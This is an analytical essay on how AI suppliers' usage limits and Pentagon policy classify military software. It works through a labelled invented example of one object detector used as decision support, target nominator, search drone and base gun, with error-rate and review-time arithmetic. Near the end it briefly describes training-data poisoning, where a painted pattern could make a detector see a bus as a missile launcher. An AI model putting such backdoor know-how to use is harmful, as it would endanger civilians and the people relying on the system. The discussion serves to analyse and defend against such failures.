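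| OpenAI's red line | Directing an autonomous weapon | No | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Directing one independently where rules require human control | Yes, unless the contract freezes the policy | Allowed | Allowed if people make the decisions that need approval | Depends on the rules |
| Google's principles, 2018–2025 | Weapons, and technology that directly facilitates injury | No | Probably allowed | Arguably prohibited | Prohibited |
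| Google's principles since 2025 | No named military use | Partly, through international law | Allowed | Depends on the oversight | Depends on the oversight |
| Anthropic's rules, October 2026 | Building targeting, fire-control or engagement software | No | Allowed | Prohibited if it involves building software | Prohibited |

Four wordings from the 2026 dispute or its aftermath explicitly limit autonomous weapons, and they differ more than the headlines about them do. Only Anthropic's October rules restrict target nomination, and only OpenAI's contract clause depends on what the Pentagon requires.

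### Villar's objection

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues in Opinio Juris that Anthropic's February limit protects less than it seems to. She grants that refusing to power unsupervised weapons may have ethical value. But in her view, such a limit suggests that the main safeguard is a person authorising the attack, and she doubts that this person can do what the law requires.

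According to Villar, the law requires a judgement about circumstances. A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while doing so, so somebody has to look at what that person is doing at the time. People make this judgement too early and too generally with autonomous weapons, while with software that recommends targets they make it at the right time but from the wrong information. The software picks out the features it treats as relevant, correlates them and produces a target profile ready for approval. The reviewer never sees the context that would give the data meaning, so the approval becomes a "nominal input". She concludes that keeping a human in the loop makes these systems look legitimate to the public without making the attacks any more careful.

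She exempts software that presents information and leaves people to work out who may be a lawful target. She therefore draws the line between decision support and target nomination, while Anthropic's February limit falls between target nomination and autonomous weapons. In the language model example, she would worry about the ranked list of 40 vehicles, which Anthropic's limit allows.

Part of her argument is too strong. A reviewer may still be able to open the files behind a software-generated target profile, and an army can require reviewers to do so. The context also matters less for a tank in a column than for a man whose status depends on his conduct. But Amodei's own reliability argument supports her. If a model is too unreliable to attack without a person, its target lists also contain mistakes, and the case for allowing those lists depends on people catching the mistakes. The output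 of the model that marked the Minab school in most of its responses would usually have matched the outdated database, and a reviewer could easily have taken the match as confirmation.

### The case for a narrow limit

A supplier could reply that a narrow limit can be checked. An inspector can test whether a weapon waits for a command before it attacks, because that depends on its settings and connections. It is much harder to establish whether a reviewer exercised real judgement. A contract could require reviewers to spend two minutes on each target, but they could spend those minutes looking at the same wrong record. A limit that bans only the clearest case also gives a supplier fewer occasions to argue with its customer during a war.

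This is a good reason to draw the line at the human act, but it helps only if the inspector has access. According to the California court, Anthropic had no such access and had to trust the Pentagon. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It can presumably examine what users ask and what the model answers. But if the answer is the position of a lorry, the text looks the same whether an officer will study it for an hour or a computer will pass it straight to a munition. A cloud supplier can more easily detect a request to rank targets than detect that nobody reviewed the answer. A ban on a function would therefore be easier for suppliers to check than the narrow limit, but it would also rule out many uses that a careful military could review properly.

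None of this answers Villar's point that harm can pass through an approval step that works exactly as the contract requires. The narrow limit is still worth having because it rules out a further danger, but it isn't evidence that the permitted uses are safe.

### Who should set the rule

The Pentagon holds that suppliers shouldn't draw these lines at all. Michael wrote that the September ruling would reassure troops because it kept private companies' views out of military command, according to MeriTalk. A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. A force that buys models from five suppliers could also face five different limits on the same operation, and a commander needs to know before an attack whether the software will work. Amodei accepts the premise, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military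 decisions.

The Pentagon can still pursue a purpose that one supplier refuses to serve, however. Lin stressed that it was free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth himself said he had many. The argument that suppliers hold a veto is stronger against limits that emerge only in use, when a model refuses a task halfway through an operation. A limit that both sides know about before signing leaves the government free to decide, provided it can replace the model in time. For this reason, Amodei offered to keep Claude available during a handover. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that under the majority's reading a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. That would leave suppliers little freedom to set even limits they disclose in advance.

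The appeal to elected government also assumes that an elected body has made a rule. Under "any lawful use" terms, the limits on autonomous weapons depend on a directive that the Pentagon writes, can waive and is revising. The existing rules require no senior review for software that ranks targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Congress could address Villar's objection by specifying what reviewers must know before they approve a machine-ranked target, without giving any supplier a say in military operations.

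## One detector in four configurations

Supplier contracts and the Pentagon's directive both apply to particular uses of software, so a buyer must decide what the software will do before it can tell which rules apply. In the example below, an army uses one detector in four ways. The example and its figures are invented. Each use is assessed with the same five questions: what the output is, who determines the target, whether force follows without further human action, what limits people set beforehand, and whether anyone has the time and information to refuse.

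The army buys a program that examines pictures from drones and fixed cameras. The program draws a box round anything that resembles an object on a chosen list, then adds a label and a score between 0 and 1. The supplier has trained it to recognise military vehicles, rockets and small drones. All four configurations use the same code.

### A map, a list, a drone and a gun

Each box appears as a symbol on an analyst's map, and the analyst counts the symbols to estimate how much military traffic a road carries. The output contains no proposed attacks, so the first question is enough to classify this use as decision support.

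Next, the army sorts the same boxes by score and sends the highest-scoring ones to a targeting cell. This is target nomination, because each box it sends is now a proposal to attack a particular vehicle. People still have to approve the target and order the strike.

Engineers then install the detector in a loitering munition. A commander draws a search area, picks "missile launcher" from the list and launches the munition, which dives on the first object that scores above a threshold. The munition is an autonomous weapon system because, although the commander chose the class of object, the software determines which launcher to hit and nobody has to act after launch.

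Finally, the army connects the detector to a gun at a base. Commanders have approved automatic fire at incoming rockets and drones in one sector of the sky, out to 3 kilometres, while a supervisor is on duty. The gun fires at any object that meets those conditions unless the supervisor stops it. This is pre-approved defensive autonomy, and under US policy the gun is also an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

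| | Analyst's map | Targeting list | Search drone | Base gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Decision support | Target nomination | Autonomous weapon system | Pre-approved defensive autonomy |
| Deciding fact | The marks propose no attack | Each entry proposes a particular vehicle, and a person must approve it | The software picks the vehicle, and the attack needs no further human act | The gun fires by itself, but only at incoming objects inside approved limits |
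| US policy | Outside the directive | Outside the directive, though targeting doctrine requires validation | Senior review before formal development and again before fielding | Exempt from senior review if supervised, limited to equipment and used against time-critical or saturation attack |
| Geneva wording | Outside, because it can't engage | Outside, as long as a person determines the specific target | Inside, because people chose only a class | Inside, for the same reason |
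| Evidence to ask for | Everyone who receives the marks; any rules for forwarding them; error rates by type of object | Time per review and share refused; other sources the reviewers see; who set the threshold | Approval documents; limits on area and time; tests in similar terrain; what it does if it finds nothing | Signed limits; logs of the operating mode; airspace procedures; a test of the stop control; false-alarm tests with birds and friendly aircraft |

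The entries for the Geneva wording assume that the drone and the gun are capable of killing someone.

The supplier can provide the error rates, but most of the other evidence has to come from the army's own records. For the drone and the gun, a reviewer could start with the operator's screen. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. If two trained operators disagree about whether the operator or the system fires the gun, the reviewer has found a problem without needing the error rates.

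### Checking 145 alerts

Suppose the army's drones film 10,000 objects in a day, of which 50 are valid targets. The detector finds 90 per cent of the targets, so it flags 45 and misses five. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,950 objects, which adds about 100 false alerts. The targeting cell receives about 145 alerts, of which about 31 per cent are correct.

The supplier could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99 per cent, because the detector classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Nearly all of those are objects it correctly ignored, which the targeting cell never sees. More than two in three alerts are wrong, but a reviewer who has seen the advertised figure may expect only one in 100 to be.

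One person who spends 20 seconds on each alert can review them all in about 48 minutes. At 10 minutes each, the work takes about 24 hours, or a full shift for three people. That is acceptable if the vehicles have been parked in a depot for weeks. If they move every hour, the army needs 24 reviewers to finish before they move again. In practice, the number of reviewers the army employs determines how thorough the review can be.

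For 90 per cent of the approved targets to be right, reviewers would have to reject 95 of the 100 false alerts without rejecting any of the 45 true ones. If they caught only half of the false alerts in a 20-second look, the cell would approve 50 wrong vehicles along with the 45 right ones. The army could measure the share of false alerts that reviewers catch by adding alerts it knows to be false to the queue and counting how many are approved.

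As with Lavender, more time helps only if reviewers have something else to look at, such as a list of aid convoys.

The share of correct alerts also depends heavily on where the army uses the detector. Suppose the same 50 targets are in a closed military area with only 100 other objects. The detector again finds 45 of them but wrongly flags only one other object, so about 98 per cent of its alerts are right. If only five of the 10,000 objects on the open road were targets, the share would fall to about 4 per cent. The detector performs equally well in all three cases, finding 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everything else.

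These figures matter even more for the search drone because no one reviews its matches. If it encounters the 10,000 objects in random order and attacks the first match, it has about a 31 per cent chance of hitting a valid target. In the closed area, the chance is about 98 per cent.

### Ten seconds at the base

An object 3 kilometres away flying straight at the base at 300 metres a second will arrive in 10 seconds. If the gun opens fire at about 2,000 yards, as Phalanx does, the supervisor has about four seconds before the first shot. That is long enough to press a stop button if the supervisor already knows that a friendly aircraft is nearby, but too short for even the targeting cell's 20-second check.

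The detector's error rates for vehicles don't apply to the gun, because the objects and the background are different. Before approving automatic fire, commanders would need a separate test with rockets, birds and friendly aircraft in that part of the sky.

The ten seconds are a good reason to approve automatic fire, but they don't mean that the gun fires automatically. The army could require an operator to approve each target and accept that some rockets would get through, in which case the gun would be semi-autonomous. It could also allow automatic fire at a slow drone that a person would have had two minutes to study, and the gun would then be autonomous.

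The other figures, such as review time and accuracy, don't determine the category either. The list is a set of target nominations whether reviewers spend 20 seconds or 10 minutes on each entry, because in both cases no vehicle is attacked until someone acts. The search drone would still be an autonomous weapon if its detector never made a mistake. The figures help answer the last of the five questions, whether a person is really able to refuse, and help estimate how many mistakes the army should expect.

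### Changes that should reopen the classification

The army can change any of these answers after delivery without touching the detector's code. Six changes should prompt it to classify the system again:

- a new threshold
- automatic forwarding
- treating silence as approval
- a wider sector or search area
- a new type of target
- a lost link

Engineers can spot some changes that affect a system's classification by using a technique from the directive's testing rules. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a system's status at a given moment its *operating state*, and a table of how the system can move between states a *state transition matrix*. In the example, the states might be "searching", "waiting for approval" and "firing". The directive requires testing of any new state in a weapon, as the Pentagon's operational test office directs, and says that changes to the matrix may mean retesting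 the whole system. An army could apply the same method to its targeting software, which the directive doesn't cover. Any new route to "firing" that bypasses a person should prompt a review of the system's classification.

Automatic forwarding can change how a detector is classified. Suppose an officer adds a rule that sends every mark scoring above 0.9 from the analyst's map to the targeting cell. The detector is now used for target nomination rather than decision support, even though the analyst's screen looks the same. If the rule sends the marks to a weapon that automatically attacks every marked object, the detector becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun report experimental programmes in which decision-support software feeds fire-control systems directly and can cue a weapon for its user. The classification in those programmes depends on whether the user must then act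 before the weapon fires.

Treating silence as approval is easier to overlook, because the reviewer and the "reject" button are still there. Suppose the targeting cell falls behind and its software starts passing each vehicle to an armed drone unless somebody objects within 60 seconds. If all 145 alerts arrive together, a reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each can check only three before the software passes the other 142 to the drone. The drone attacks unless a person stops it, so the software and the drone together form an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the vehicles instead go to an aircrew who must still decide whether to attack, the system still counts as target nomination, but the targeting cell has stopped approving most of the targets.

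A weapon's classification depends partly on what its software does when it loses its communications link. A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to select and engage new targets autonomously if communications failed. The 2023 edition omits that rule, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as engaging only targets that an operator has selected. A drone programmed to look for another vehicle when its radio fails therefore has an autonomous mode. The army should reclassify the drone when engineers install that fallback, even if the link has never failed.

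Changing the threshold usually doesn't change the system's category, but it can make the review unworkable. Suppose the army lowers the threshold so that the detector finds 48 of the 50 targets but wrongly flags 3 per cent of everything else. The cell then receives about 347 alerts, of which only about 14 per cent are right. Reviewing each for 10 minutes would take about 58 hours, up from 24. Without more reviewers, the cell will have to spend less time on each vehicle even though a larger share of the alerts are wrong.

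The search drone's programme office could argue that a threshold is only a setting, so lowering it doesn't "substantially" change the algorithm that senior officials approved. Another provision of the directive fits this case better. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This monitoring should catch a jump from 145 alerts to 347.

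Widening a search area can be as harmful as lowering the threshold. If a commander extends the drone's search from the closed area to the open road, the share of correct matches falls from about 98 per cent to about 31 per cent. Tripling the width of the gun's sector may bring in an airport's approach path that commanders never considered when they approved automatic fire. Both systems stay in the same category, but much of the justification for approving them no longer applies.

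A new type of target also makes the old test results unreliable, and under US policy the gun can lose its exemption from senior review. Commanders could add another model of rocket after a successful test, but if they set the gun to fire at people approaching the fence, it would no longer target only equipment and would need that review.

### Whether function is enough

The example has so far classified the detector by what its output is for. Wood and colleagues favour this approach. They argue that people should stop debating "military AI" as a single thing, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and objections to one system often don't apply to another. The detector's four uses support their argument. The main worry with the targeting list is that its reviewers will be hurried, but the search drone has no reviewers. The drone's commander has to worry that conditions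 will change after launch, which matters much less to an analyst counting lorries.

But a system's function alone doesn't show how it is likely to fail. Wood and colleagues compare two intelligence tools offered by American companies. Clearview AI's tool recognises faces and may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Primer's analyses intercepted speech and may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Both are decision support, but a test designed for one would miss the likely faults of the other.

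A reviewer needs to know both what the software is and what people use it for. Wood and colleagues have few concerns about GAMECHANGER, a language-model tool that helps Pentagon staff find policy documents, because it mainly searches and retrieves. They are much more worried about language models that write reports, which can invent facts.

The taxonomy leaves out a third element, the particular deployment. In the example, the software and its function stay the same, but the share of alerts that are correct ranges from 31 to 98 per cent, depending only on what else is in the area.

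The omission also weakens one of their examples. They question whether a South Korean anti-tank missile has enough training data, because its 800,000 frames would amount to only about 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video. But a detector could learn far more from 800,000 varied photographs than from ten hours of film of the same tank. A buyer would learn more from the missile's error rates in the places where it will be used than from the number of frames.

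Blanchard and Bruun give more weight to deployment. They identify three factors that affect how likely either kind of system is to cause unintended harm:

- *Operating conditions* include how cluttered and changeable the surroundings are. The open road and the closed area differ in this respect.
- *Affordances* are what the hardware and software make possible, such as a connection from the targeting list to a weapon.
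- *Control architectures* determine who can authorise an attack and how much of the process is automatic. Treating silence as approval changes this factor.

They still think function matters, because autonomous weapons *execute* targeting decisions, while decision-support systems *inform* them. This creates different legal difficulties. The drone commander's legal assessment may be out of date by the time of the attack, and the list's reviewers may rely too heavily on the software.

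Blanchard and Bruun add that if people merely approve whatever the software recommends, the system is at worst a "de facto" autonomous weapon. A more useful entry for the targeting list would give "target nomination" as the category and "20 seconds per vehicle, no second source, two alerts in three wrong" as the risk. The category shows which rules apply, and the risk shows what the army has to fix.

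Separate entries also avoid the assumption that more autonomy always means more danger. In the closed area, about one in 46 of the search drone's matches is wrong. On the open road, if a targeting cell's quick review catches half of the false alerts, 50 of the 95 vehicles it approves are wrong. On these figures, the autonomous drone is much less likely than the targeting cell to pick the wrong object.

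An aircrew may still notice a mistake on the list before dropping a bomb, whereas nobody can correct the drone, and civilians might enter the closed area an hour after launch. These are good reasons to approve the drone only under strict conditions, but they don't justify using the list without comparable review.

The best argument for relying on function alone is that function is harder to dispute than risk. An office that wants its weapon in service quickly can always find reasons to call the risk low, but it can't easily deny that a munition attacks without a command. Function should therefore determine which approvals are compulsory, and a risk assessment should be able to add checks but not remove them. The US exemption for defensive guns does remove a check partly because the risk is lower, but its conditions are written in advance and apply to every programme, so no office judges the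 risk of its own gun.

Some risks come with the detector wherever the army installs it. Wood and colleagues cite research showing that as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data can compromise a language model. An image detector is a different kind of program, but suppose an enemy had corrupted its training pictures so that a certain painted pattern made a bus look like a missile launcher. The analyst would count too many launchers, the targeting list would include buses, and the drone would hit one. The army should test for this flaw once and record the result wherever the detector is used, so that nobody assumes it is safe in a weapon because it caused no trouble when it only marked objects on a map.

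Existing legal reviews don't fully cover these shared components. Blanchard and Bruun write that the Article 36 duty to review new weapons clearly covers autonomous weapons, but less clearly covers decision-support software. They report that the ICRC thinks such software needs review if it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. On that view, the targeting list would need a legal review, but the traffic map probably wouldn't.

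Diplomats face a similar choice over decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: include these systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or do nothing specific. They consider all three defensible but recommend that states consider a separate process, which would leave room for subjects the weapons talks rarely cover, such as surveillance and human rights. They also warn that two processes could produce overlapping or contradictory rules. In the example, an engineer could move the detector from one set of rules to the other in an afternoon by connecting the targeting list to a munition.
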